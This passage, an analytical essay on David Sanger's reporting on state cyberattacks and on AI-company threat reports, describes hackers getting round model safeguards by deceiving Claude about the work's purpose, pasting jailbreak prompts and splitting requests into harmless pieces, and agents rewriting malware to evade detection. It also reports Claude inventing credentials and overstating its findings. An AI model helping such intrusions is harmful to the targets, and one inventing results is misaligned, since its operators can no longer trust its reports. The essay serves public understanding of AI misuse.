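# David E. Sanger's reporting on state hackers and artificial intelligence

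## Sanger's reporting on cyber conflict before and after the arrival of chatbots

David E. Sanger is the chief Washington correspondent of The New York Times. He joined the paper in 1982 and has spent most of his career on foreign policy, national security and the spread of nuclear weapons. He has written four books: *The Inheritance* (2009), on the world that George W. Bush left to Barack Obama; *Confront and Conceal* (2012), on Obama's foreign policy and covert operations; *The Perfect Weapon* (2018), on cyber conflict; and *New Cold Wars* (2024), on America's rivalry with China and Russia.

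Much of this work concerns state hackers, people who break into computer systems for a government as employees, contractors or allies it tolerates. They often get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an attacker enter or take control. An exploit is the code or technique that uses the flaw. Attribution is the judgment of who was behind an attack and the degree of confidence in it. The public usually learns of such judgments from governments, reporters or threat reports, in which companies describe misuse or attacks they have detected.

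AI became part of the subject with large language models, which learn from text and can answer questions and write prose and computer code. OpenAI made them famous with ChatGPT in late 2022. An AI agent is such a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a series of steps with little human direction.

### Stuxnet

Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reported that Obama had secretly stepped up cyberattacks on Natanz, the underground plant where Iran enriches uranium. The programme, code-named Olympic Games, began under George W. Bush. Its best-known product was Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that spread beyond the plant in the summer of 2010. Sanger reported that the United States and Israel had built it together.

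Natanz had no connection to the internet, so the attack happened in stages. The Americans first got a small program called a beacon into the plant's control computers to map how they ran the centrifuges, the machines that purify uranium by spinning it at supersonic speed. The National Security Agency (NSA) and Unit 8200 of the Israeli military then wrote the worm. The Americans tested it on centrifuges of the same type, which Libya had given up in 2003. Spies and unwitting workers carried the worm into Natanz, at first on thumb drives. It recorded normal operations for weeks, then changed the centrifuges' speed so sharply that they broke, while the control room kept receiving signals that everything was normal.

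The account is based on eighteen months of interviews with American, European and Israeli officials and outside experts. None of them would let Sanger name them, because the programme was still secret and parts of it were still running. The few people he did name, such as the former CIA director Michael Hayden, avoided discussing the programme directly.

Stuxnet's code pointed to its target but didn't show who wrote it. In a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *The Perfect Weapon* (2019), Sanger recalled that the worm acted only on systems with 164 machines attached. He and his colleague William Broad knew that Iran grouped its centrifuges in 164s, so the target was fairly plain. The security companies that analyzed the worm reached no conclusion about who had written it, and that information had to come from officials. Within days of Sanger's report, Ellen Nakashima and Joby Warrick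 of The Washington Post also cited officials in attributing the worm to the United States and Israel, as Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) noted. Their report supports Sanger's main claim but may not be independent confirmation, since both papers could have been talking to the same people.

The extent of the damage is less certain. Sanger wrote that the attacks after the worm's escape knocked out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning. Officials inside the Obama administration estimated that Iran's programme was delayed by 18 months to two years, but other experts doubted this. A Red Cross teaching case with the same title as Sanger's article (D'Ascanio, 2015) sets extracts from the article beside a December 2010 assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. The institute described one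 attack sequence in which the worm sped the centrifuges up from their normal 1,064 hertz to 1,410 for 15 minutes, then some 27 days later slowed them towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes. It also counted about 1,000 lost centrifuges, but dated their removal to late 2009 or early 2010, months before the escape. If both accounts refer to the same centrifuges, one of them has the date wrong.

Sanger's accounts also differ on a smaller point. In 2012 he wrote that it was unclear who had introduced the programming error that let the worm out, but in the 2019 talk he said that the Israelis had.

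According to people in the meetings, Obama worried that if the United States admitted to using such weapons, others could justify using them too. In the talk, Sanger said that this is what happened, and he pointed to Iran's later attacks on American banks and on the oil company Saudi Aramco, where hackers wiped 30,000 computers. These attacks did come after Stuxnet, but it is much harder to establish whether Iran would have held back without it.

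### Why states favour cyberattacks

*The Perfect Weapon* generalises from cases like this one to argue, as Sanger put it in the 2019 talk, that cyberattacks have become the main way countries fight each other short of war. They cost little and are easy to deny, and the same skills can be used for spying, sabotage, theft and political manipulation. Attackers can also keep the harm low enough to avoid a military response. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, Sanger said that a nuclear weapon has an on/off button, whereas a cyberweapon works more like a thermostat.

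Sanger's best example is the attack on Sony. In 2014 North Korean hackers, angry about a comedy in which journalists try to kill Kim Jong-un, wiped about 70 percent of the company's computers. Sanger says Obama's first reaction was that this sounded like vandalism. The United States eventually imposed sanctions, which Sanger doubts the North Koreans even felt. He told Fitch that the response would have been stronger if they had blown up Sony's computer centre. The Washington Times (2018) quoted a passage of the book in which he writes that these attacks "rarely leave smoking ruins" and that Washington does not know what to do about them.

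Deniability is probably less important to this argument than the book's title suggests. Washington publicly blamed North Korea for the Sony hack within weeks. Sanger told Fitch that by July 2016 the Times was reporting the CIA's high confidence that Russia had stolen Democratic Party emails. The trouble was that the government responded poorly after attributing an attack, or did not attribute it publicly at all. Russian hackers had earlier entered unclassified systems at the White House, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the administration neither named them in public nor penalized them. Sanger infers that Vladimir Putin concluded nobody would care about a hack of a party committee. That is a guess about Putin's reasoning, but if it is right, deterrence failed for a reason governments could do something about.

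The thermostat comparison can also overstate how well attackers control cyberweapons. Sanger told The CyberWire, in *David Sanger from NYT discussing his latest book, The Perfect Weapon* (2020), that an attacker can control a cyberweapon's effects and aim it very carefully, but Stuxnet spread around the world by mistake. In 2017, North Korea's WannaCry attack, which Sanger traces to code stolen from the NSA, shut down much of the British health service.

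Sanger's remark in the Fitch interview about how long cyberattacks take to prepare looks more important now than it did then. Asked how terrorists and rogue states might come to fight in this way, Sanger answered that terrorists had not yet used cyberweapons in very sophisticated ways. An attack takes weeks or months of practice and about a year to set up, and he called the resulting lack of quick strikes a blessing. The weapons were cheap next to missiles, but they took a lot of skilled people's time. Fitch, listing the book's reasons for distrusting nuclear analogies, mentioned that AI would soon make cyber conflict too fast for humans to step in.

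### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into American infrastructure, including telecommunications on the Pacific island of Guam. American forces would depend on Guam's ports and air base in a war over Taiwan. On 24 May 2023, Microsoft (2023) published a threat report on the group, and the NSA and allied agencies issued a joint warning. The same day, the Times ran *Chinese Malware Hits Systems on Guam. Is Taiwan the Real Target?* (2023), which the security site OODA Loop credits to Sanger. The Times followed in July with a longer article, which the Star Tribune reprinted without a byline.

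The two Times articles differ on what the hackers were after. In May the intrusions appeared to be espionage for the time being, though the hackers could later do something worse. By July officials were telling the paper that the aim appeared to be disruption, and a congressional official called the code "a ticking time bomb". Microsoft had been more cautious, with only "moderate confidence" that the group was building the means to cut communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The July article also reported a dispute inside the administration over whether the hackers mainly meant to hamper the military or to disrupt civilian life.

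Nobody in the government disputed that the hackers were Chinese, but the government had not disclosed why it thought so. Microsoft described the group's methods command by command but did not explain what tied them to China. More than a dozen officials and industry experts had talked to the Times, most of them anonymously. Chinese officials did not respond to the paper's questions about the code and have repeatedly denied such operations.

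The July article's frequent use of the word "malware" can also mislead. According to Microsoft, the hackers rarely used malware once they were inside. They entered through internet-facing Fortinet security devices, took account credentials from them, and then mostly signed in as legitimate users and worked with the tools already on the machines. They hid where they came from by sending their traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers. In the July article, George Barnes, then deputy director of the NSA, described much the same method, in which hackers steal an administrator's credentials and can then go anywhere and plant code at will. An intruder who looks like an employee at work is harder to spot than a malicious file, which a defender can delete.

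The case is an odd one for deterrence, because a weapon can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. One of President Biden's senior advisers, speaking to the Times, wondered whether the Chinese were preparing for something or sending a signal. American officials also had to consider what their response would reveal. They briefly considered leaving the code in place and watching it, but senior White House officials decided to remove it wherever they could find it, even though this could show China which intrusions the Americans could detect and which they were missing.

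### The first articles on AI

In the same month, Sanger turned to AI and war in *The Next Fear on A.I.* (2023), which starts from the limits that Biden had put on selling advanced chips to China. Officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council saw the limits partly as arms control, because without the chips the Chinese military might take longer to build AI weapons, and governments would have time to agree on rules. Sanger wrote that ChatGPT had made the limits look like a temporary fix.

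The article contains more questions than findings, and Sanger is open about that, calling the foreboding "vague, but deeply worrisome". He is fairly definite that AI can speed up battlefield decisions so much that it creates new risks of accidental strikes or strikes based on false alarms. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told him that nobody had solved the problem of defending against attacks faster than human decision-making. Sanger cites the Patriot missile as a precedent. It has long had an automatic mode for targets that come in too fast for its crew, with humans supposed to be standing by to abort.

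Sanger asked whether ChatGPT could help people who never had easy access to destructive technology, but did not claim that it would. Chatbots already refused to explain how to blow up a dam or cripple nuclear centrifuges, but he expected such refusals to slow misuse without stopping it. Tom Burt of Microsoft thought that AI would help defenders more than attackers, because defenders could spot odd behaviour sooner. Other experts disagreed. The article described no case of a state hacker using a chatbot, and the first company disclosure of such use came in 2024.

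Four months later there was a case, though it involved propaganda rather than hacking. Sanger and Myers (2023), in *China Sows Disinformation About Hawaii Fires Using New Techniques*, reported that Chinese accounts had blamed the deadly August wildfires on Maui on a secret American "weather weapon" and illustrated the posts with pictures that appeared to come from AI programs. The evidence came from researchers, most of them named, at Microsoft, the security company Recorded Future, the RAND Corporation and elsewhere. Microsoft found the posts in 31 languages. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, in *Chinese operatives use AI to spread conspiratorial narratives about Hawaii wildfires*, counted at least 85 fake social media accounts in the network. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry said that if anyone was spreading disinformation, it was the Times. VOA, the American government's international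 broadcaster, rated her statement false.

AI supplied pictures that made a false story look more believable, presumably at low cost, though nobody in the article measured savings in money or time. Sanger and Myers reported early signs that few users had engaged with the wildest claims. William Marcellino of RAND warned of a future "critical jump forward" in influence operations. Clint Watts of Microsoft was more struck by the covert accounts that China was building, and compared them to those Russia had in 2015, the year before it used them to try to influence an American election.

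### Unnamed officials

Sanger's sources changed over these eleven years. The Stuxnet story came almost entirely from unnamed officials, the Volt Typhoon story from unnamed officials and a company's threat report, and the Hawaii story mainly from company and academic researchers. Comparisons with earlier weapons appear in the Stuxnet article, in Sanger's talk and interviews about *The Perfect Weapon*, and in the first article on AI. His favourite comparison is with the aeroplane. He told Fitch that cyberweapons were at about the stage aeroplanes had reached in the First World War, when armies had them but only a faint idea of what they could be used for. Such an analogy helps readers see what might happen, but it is not evidence that it will.

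The main objection to unnamed officials is that readers cannot tell who is talking, how much that person saw, or what the person stood to gain. On the day the Times story was published, *Obama 'Sped Up Wave Of Cyberattacks Against Iran,' Says 'NYT'* (2012), from the public radio station KAZU, passed on The Guardian's speculation about why administration officials had decided to talk. The story did show a president in command of a daring secret programme, five months before an election. Sanger described the danger himself when he told Fitch that the government mischaracterised its intelligence before the Iraq war, and that reporters could not find the flaws in time because so much of the material was secret.

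The usual defence of reporting on secret programmes is that the alternative is silence. Sanger argued at the Carnegie Council that Americans debated for decades when to use nuclear weapons, even though the designs were secret, but cannot have that debate about cyberweapons if nobody will admit to having them. As of 2019 the government had still not acknowledged Olympic Games.

Officials who talk to reporters also run a risk. The Stuxnet stories set off an FBI leak investigation that lasted four years. In October 2016 General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty to making false statements to the investigators. Sanger's article had named him among those who brought the idea to Bush and those who had to tell Obama that the worm had escaped.

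Cartwright pleaded guilty to lying about disclosures, not to making them, and his plea did not establish who had told Sanger what. The case does show why an official would refuse to be quoted by name, and a four-year criminal inquiry is hard to reconcile with the idea that the White House planted the whole story. But it does not confirm the details of Sanger's account. Outsiders could compare the reported number of broken centrifuges with what nuclear inspectors saw at Natanz, but readers have only the word of people who say they know what happened in the Situation Room that Joe Biden burst out, "It's got to be the Israelis."

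## The 2024 disclosure by Microsoft and OpenAI, and the reports that followed

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that five groups of state hackers, from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, had been using OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI had closed their accounts. This was the first time companies had reported hackers using chatbots. The groups were already established, not the newcomers to destructive technology that Sanger had wondered about in 2023.

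The two companies are close partners and divided the work. Microsoft explained in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that it had started with computers and online accounts it already tied to known groups, then passed its findings to OpenAI, which looked for the same people among its users. Microsoft was then tracking more than 300 groups, 160 of them working for states. Because the search began with known hackers, it would mostly find them and reveal little about anyone else.

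### The five groups

Microsoft names hacking groups after weather, with one kind for each country. Forest Blizzard is a unit of Russian military intelligence that other researchers call Fancy Bear. American prosecutors have charged its officers over the theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016. The group asked the models about satellite communications and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to the war in Ukraine. It also sought help with simple scripts for tasks such as handling files.

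Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, had spent 2023 posing as universities and charities to get experts on the country to reply with their views. It used the models to find more such experts and to draft messages probably meant for them. It also asked the models about publicly known vulnerabilities, including one in a Microsoft support tool.

Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, asked for phishing emails, which are meant to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files and links. One was written to look as if it came from an international development agency. Another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website about feminism that the hackers had built. The group also asked for help with web and app code, and for ways to switch off antivirus software.

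The other two groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon, whose targets are mostly in Asia, researched companies and security tools, debugged code, and produced translations and text that was likely for phishing. It also asked about commands for use after breaking into a system. Salmon Typhoon, which has attacked American defence contractors before, used the models much like a search engine. It looked up intelligence agencies, well-known people and other hacking groups, translated technical papers, and asked how to hide a running program. It also sought help with code that could be malicious, but the model declined, in the only refusal either company described.

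There was little reason for a model to refuse most of the other requests. A polite letter to a professor is harmful only if the sender is someone like a spy, and many honest people need help debugging a script. Sanger had expected refusals to slow misuse, but models rarely refused these requests.

OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what free tools without AI already provided. Earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside experts had suggested the same. Microsoft had found no significant attacks using the models it was monitoring. It is better placed than most to notice such an attack because it sells security software to many organisations, but an email drafted by a chatbot looks much like any other. Neither company said how many accounts OpenAI had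 closed or what would keep the hackers from opening new ones, and OpenAI conceded that it could not stop every instance of misuse.

*Hacking with AI* (2024), published the same month by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, offered some independent support. In June 2023, the group had people with varying hacking experience play cyber war games, some with ChatGPT and others with search engines and other online resources. The study concluded that AI helped most with deceiving people. It found less evidence that AI gave skilled hackers new capabilities, and language models did not seem to beat existing tools at discovering vulnerabilities. These findings were similar to those from the search of customer accounts, though both concerned the models of 2023.

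Sanger's colleague Cade Metz wrote the Times's article on the disclosure and stressed how mundane the uses were. Others found the disclosure unsurprising. *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI* (Bajak, 2024) quotes Amit Yoran, who ran the security company Tenable, as saying that "of course" bad actors were using the models.

There is no sign that Sanger commented on the disclosure. The nearest thing is an interview about *New Cold Wars* that the public radio station WMUK (2024) carried two months later. Sanger called the role of technology companies in defending America and its allies "quite critical", but his example began with the Munich Security Conference of 2022 and did not involve chatbots.

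### Later reports

In January 2025 Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* reported that state hackers from more than 20 countries had used the company's AI assistant, Gemini. The 2024 disclosure by Microsoft and OpenAI about ChatGPT had covered four countries. The two counts don't show how much the practice spread in that year, because Microsoft published a sample, while Google reviewed the activity of the groups it knew.

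Iranian hackers were the heaviest users of Gemini, with more than ten groups using it. One of them, APT42, accounted for over 30 percent of the Iranian hackers' use, and spent much of it researching defence experts and writing phishing messages. Many of the Chinese hackers' questions could have come from IT administrators, but some were about getting deeper into other people's networks. North Koreans drafted cover letters, probably for a scheme to place secret IT workers in Western companies. Russian hackers used Gemini little, perhaps only because they preferred something else.

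Some users tried to get Gemini to break its safety rules by pasting in publicly available prompts. According to Google, these attempts failed, and at least one hacker gave up. Google's overall conclusion was close to the one Microsoft and OpenAI had reached the year before. AI let hackers work faster and at higher volume, but they had not developed new capabilities with it. Google competes with OpenAI and was looking at a different model, so its agreement lends some support to that conclusion.

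Novelty is a demanding test, though, and may be the wrong one. Sanger had called it a blessing that cyberattacks take so long to prepare. If AI shortens that work, states can attack more often with methods that are decades old. None of these companies measured how much time their models had saved hackers, so their reports don't show whether AI has made attacks faster to prepare.

Between its first report and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks, including scams and propaganda operations as well as hacking groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) again found no new offensive capabilities, but more of the people the company banned seemed to be using several companies' models. The evidence that state hackers were doing this is thinner than the headlines suggested. A propaganda operation that was probably Russian had ChatGPT write instructions for making videos,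 apparently for use in other models. A group of Chinese-language hackers asked ChatGPT what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, including the mass production of phishing emails, but OpenAI could not tell whether they did so.

Those hackers were not experts. They discussed the finer points of encrypting their traffic but then used a simple fixed key. They had ChatGPT polish the tone of their emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures. In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal got around refusals by asking for harmless-looking pieces of code and, OpenAI believed, assembling them elsewhere. State hackers could do the same, which would leave even less for a company to notice.

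The next month Google (2025) reported a sharper change. Beyond using AI to be more productive, some attackers had deployed malicious programs that call on a model while running and alter their behaviour. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, described one called HONESTCUE. It sends Gemini a request for code, then compiles and runs the result in memory, leaving no file for antivirus software to find. The request on its own looks innocent. Google did not connect HONESTCUE to any state. It suspected one person or a small group with modest skills, still testing the idea.

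The February report's main advance in covering state hackers was that Google could now connect some conversations with Gemini to what happened afterwards. Earlier reports had mostly shown hackers asking questions. One group, which Google could not attribute to a country, asked Gemini for account credentials and email addresses, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A Chinese group used Gemini to collect information on people in Pakistan and soon had similar targets there.

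Some Chinese groups were also moving towards AI agents. APT31 posed to Gemini as a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, software that connects models to hacking tools, and had Gemini analyse weaknesses and draw up test plans against specific American targets. Another Chinese group used Gemini several days a week and tried to build an AI tool for auditing code. Google wrote that language models had become "essential tools" for state hackers' research and phishing, but had produced no "breakthrough capabilities".

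*Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle*, an article on the news site CyberScoop, said that no state group in the February report had automated large parts of an attack with Gemini, in contrast to the Chinese spying campaign run largely by AI that Anthropic reported in 2025. Google did not put it in those words. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, suggested to CyberScoop that spies might not want such automation if it made them easier to detect, and that small criminal outfits would gain more from AI than states would. The concern about detection is plausible for a group that hopes to stay in a network for years, but less so for one that wants to break things quickly.

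The finding was soon out of date. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale application" of AI models. That judgment covers attackers in general and drew on Google's work at hacked companies as well as on Gemini.

### What a company can see

An AI company can observe little beyond the use of its own service. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that it could not verify what its users did elsewhere. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) quotes Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, as saying that when hackers spread their work over several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them. If hackers run a model on their own computers, no AI company has any record of it. A finding that state hackers got little out of ChatGPT or Gemini therefore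 doesn't establish how much they got out of AI overall.

Companies also use different criteria to choose which cases they publish. In 2024 Microsoft presented a sample that it thought best represented the techniques defenders should track. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and were the most notable it had found. Some of the dramatic escalation that appears when the two are compared will therefore come from how the cases were selected. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it was detecting, though it did include technical clues that other security teams could use. Without overall figures, a rise in published cases could mean more hacking with AI or just better detection.

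Attribution is harder still for an outsider to check. In 2024 neither company explained what tied a particular account to a particular group, and Google said only that it used "a wide variety of technical signals". The companies have a decent reason to withhold this, since hackers who learn how they were recognised can avoid the same mistake. But readers then have to rely on labels, which can be misreported. CyberScoop described the group that consulted Gemini several days a week as North Korean, when Google had called it Chinese.

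OpenAI was more forthcoming in October 2025. It said that some Korean-language accounts resembled a campaign other researchers had linked to North Korea, but that it could not itself attribute the accounts to that country. The admission was useful because readers would have assumed North Korea was responsible.

The companies also have a commercial interest in telling customers that hackers gain little from their models and that their safeguards work. Microsoft's 2024 post mentioned its AI product for security teams. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the specific cases than to a company's assessment of its own safeguards. They don't make the findings false, and a company that cared only about its image could have kept quiet about its Iranian and North Korean users.

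Despite these faults, the companies' reports contain evidence that nobody else can supply. Security researchers could analyze Stuxnet because copies of it had spread around the world, but a hacker's conversation with a chatbot is available only to the hacker and the company that runs the chatbot. The victim of a phishing email sees the finished message and can't tell who or what wrote it. Sanger's interviewer on WMUK quoted a Biden adviser from *New Cold Wars* who said that governments used to have perfect information and that companies have it now. The adviser was right that companies hold the records, although the information in these reports is not perfect.

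Outsiders can sometimes check part of a company's account. Two security firms that track hacking groups through their attacks, Proofpoint and Volexity, already knew of the Chinese-language hackers in OpenAI's October report. The hackers had reportedly used at least one email address both to open a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages, and some of the code they worked on with ChatGPT resembled malware the two firms had described.

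## Anthropic's 2025 report of a Chinese spying campaign run largely by AI

On 13 November 2025, a month after OpenAI's report, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had directed a model to break into networks, not just asked it for advice. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labelled the group GTG-1002 and called it Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's shorter announcement under the same title expressed "high confidence" in this attribution. The hackers used Claude Code, an AI agent that Anthropic sells mainly to programmers.

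Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. It spent ten days working out how far the operation went, closing accounts as it found them and alerting the authorities and the organisations affected. The hackers had gone after about 30 targets in several countries and got into a handful. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run largely without people, and the first in which an AI agent had entered important targets to collect intelligence.

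### What the hackers did and what Claude did

People chose the targets and built the software that directed several copies of Claude and tracked their results. They also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work.

Claude then surveyed the targets' networks, several at a time, and looked for vulnerabilities. It wrote exploits for the ones it found, and a person approved the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected credentials, worked out which systems they opened and moved through the network. People reviewed the credentials and decided whether it could enter especially sensitive systems. Claude had the most freedom when searching databases and sorting their contents by value to an intelligence service. A person approved the final choice of what to steal. Claude kept records throughout, so the hackers could resume after an interruption. Anthropic saw signs that the hackers later passed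 their access to other teams.

In one example Anthropic gave, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and a person contributed five to twenty minutes of work.

Overall, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity, so the figure is a share of effort and a poor measure of who made the important choices, since a person can approve a break-in in two minutes. In the shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions "per hacking campaign". The full report sometimes uses "campaign" for the work against a single target. If the announcement did too, people probably made dozens of these decisions in all.

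The hackers mostly used free security programs for jobs such as scanning networks and cracking passwords, and wrote their own software to connect these programs to Claude. Anthropic saw this as a warning that groups with less skill and money could assemble something similar.

### Invented credentials and a corrected figure

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic wrote that the hackers therefore had to check all of its results carefully, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But ten minutes isn't long to check several hours of unreliable work. Either the hackers were less careful than Anthropic suggested, or its examples leave out some of their labour.

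Anthropic also made a mistake in its announcement, which first put Claude's peak speed at thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second", which is hundreds of times slower. No human hacker could keep up with even the corrected speed. Ordinary scanning programs have run faster than that for decades, but they can't read the results and decide what to try next.

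### The dispute

Some early coverage claimed more than Anthropic had. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) described the case as "fully automated" and quoted Senator Chris Murphy, who warned that AI would "destroy us" unless Congress made regulating it a priority. Security researchers were much less impressed. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their objections from Ars Technica, The Guardian and other outlets.

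Kevin Beaumont, one of those researchers, wrote that the hackers "aren't inventing something new here". Others had found that AI agents needed human help to complete multi-step attacks and automated hacking little better than much older tools. Defenders already knew how to deal with the free programs that GTG-1002 used. The critics also thought that a handful of successes in about 30 attempts undercut the claim of a dangerous new capability. That argument is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how many of the same targets a human team would have broken into, and a spy agency that can try 30 organisations with little staff time may be content with a handful of successes.

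The thin evidence is harder to excuse. Anthropic did not name any victims, or explain how it had detected the hackers or why it thought they worked for China. It also published no internet addresses or code samples that other security teams could look for in their own records. Proofpoint and Volexity had recognised some of the hackers in OpenAI's October report, but Anthropic gave outsiders almost no details that would let them do the same. Some experts also wanted to see the hackers' prompts. Anthropic had an obvious reason to keep those private, since they might have helped other attackers, but that reason does not apply to addresses that defenders could have blocked.

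Critics also pointed out that Anthropic stood to gain from the story. The company argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence, which would give defenders a reason to buy it. Martin Peers of the technology news site The Information compared this to the gun lobby's claim that people need guns to protect themselves. A month earlier David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. But the story also embarrassed Anthropic, which had to admit that hackers had got past its safeguards and used its product against governments.

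Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* agreed with the sceptics that the tools were unsophisticated, but argued that the tempo was new because no team of people could match it. It also argued that automation suited China's hacking contractors, who run much like businesses, attack many organisations and sell what they steal. On this view, GTG-1002 was using AI to cut costs, as any company might. A congressional hearing in December covered the case at length.

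Beaumont and Just Security can both be right, because Beaumont was talking about methods and Just Security about labour. Labour matters more to Sanger's old point that cyberattacks took too long to prepare for quick strikes. Claude spent a few hours on a break-in, which suggests that some of that preparation had become much faster. But Anthropic did not time a human team on the same job, and stealing records from a database is far simpler than wrecking centrifuges in a plant with no internet connection.

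### The Times's coverage

The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the Times's news article without a byline, so there is no basis for crediting it to Sanger or anyone else at the Times. The reprint, *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), reports that Anthropic did not identify the targets or disclose how it had found the hackers and linked them to China. It also quotes James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research group in Canberra, who said that the attack was not fully automated but showed that hackers could hand large parts of their work to AI.

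The article leaves out that most of the attempted intrusions failed and that Claude invented some of its results, which would have made the attack look less impressive. It does include a reply from China. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 14 November that he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. The Star's headline described the claim as "refuted by China", which is too strong for a general denial by someone who said he didn't know the report.

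*A.I. Agents Usher in a New Era of Cyberespionage* (2025), from The New York Times' business newsletter DealBook, used stronger language, calling the disclosure "stunning". It also quoted Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who had told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers carried out the campaign "literally with the click of a button". According to Anthropic's own account, however, people reviewed the work and approved the next step several times. The Journal reported that the hackers sometimes had to ask Claude whether it was sure.

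The newsletter also gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, on the same day that Anthropic corrected that figure. Unlike the news article, it mentioned the invented credentials. It also raised the question, partly answered ten months later, of what would happen when hackers tried the same thing with open-source models, which their makers control less closely.

### Anthropic's report of September 2026

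On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a threat report on misuse since the previous December. The company wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* went further, summarising the report as finding that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

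The best evidence for this is the case of a French-speaking political activist who apparently worked alone. With Claude's help, this person attacked European parties, media and think tanks, broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. In another case, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

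Other hackers in the report were already skilled. Anthropic traced attacks on roughly 50 organisations to a Chinese-speaking group. Two of its members were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one of them had interned at a security company. One of the group's automated projects found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.

State hackers were gaining from AI too. A Russian-speaking hacker, whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. The hacker stole from drone manufacturers and took over the WhatsApp accounts of former Ukrainian officials. AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. AI now lets a lone criminal do much of what once took a team, but governments that already have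 teams can use the same models. The cases support Anthropic's wording about labour and tools better than CyberScoop's about skill.

In most of the hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took. Anthropic wrote that the method it had described in November 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. If that is right, the researchers who doubted that agents could manage multi-step attacks were wrong, or soon would be. The hackers did this without Mythos, Anthropic's restricted line of models.

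Most of this evidence again came from one company, Anthropic, which was planning to sell its shares to the public that autumn, as WDBO, a Florida radio station, pointed out. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". That complaint was less fair than it would have been in 2025, because this time Anthropic published technical clues for several of the cases, and Microsoft had already described the method the Russian hacker used to infect guests' devices through hotel Wi-Fi.

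The 2025 case has become no easier to check. Anthropic's new report called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", although the company had earlier been highly confident that China was behind it. The report used "suspected" for state groups generally, so the change may mean nothing, but Anthropic didn't explain it.

Evidence from outside the AI companies suggested that other spies were using AI more discreetly. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, described GTG-1002's campaign as an apparent experiment that was "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful". Uren contrasted it with SilkParasite, a group that spied on Central Asian governments and that the security company Bitdefender linked to China with medium confidence. SilkParasite's malware contained leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys, both signs of AI-assisted programming.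 Two of its programs were written in different languages but had the same overall design, perhaps because the hackers had AI write both from one specification.

Bitdefender acknowledged that the similarity was not conclusive. If its reading is correct, SilkParasite used AI to build better-hidden malware but did not have AI run the break-ins. That fits John Hultquist's suggestion that spies might avoid automation that made them easier to detect.

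### Models on hacked computers

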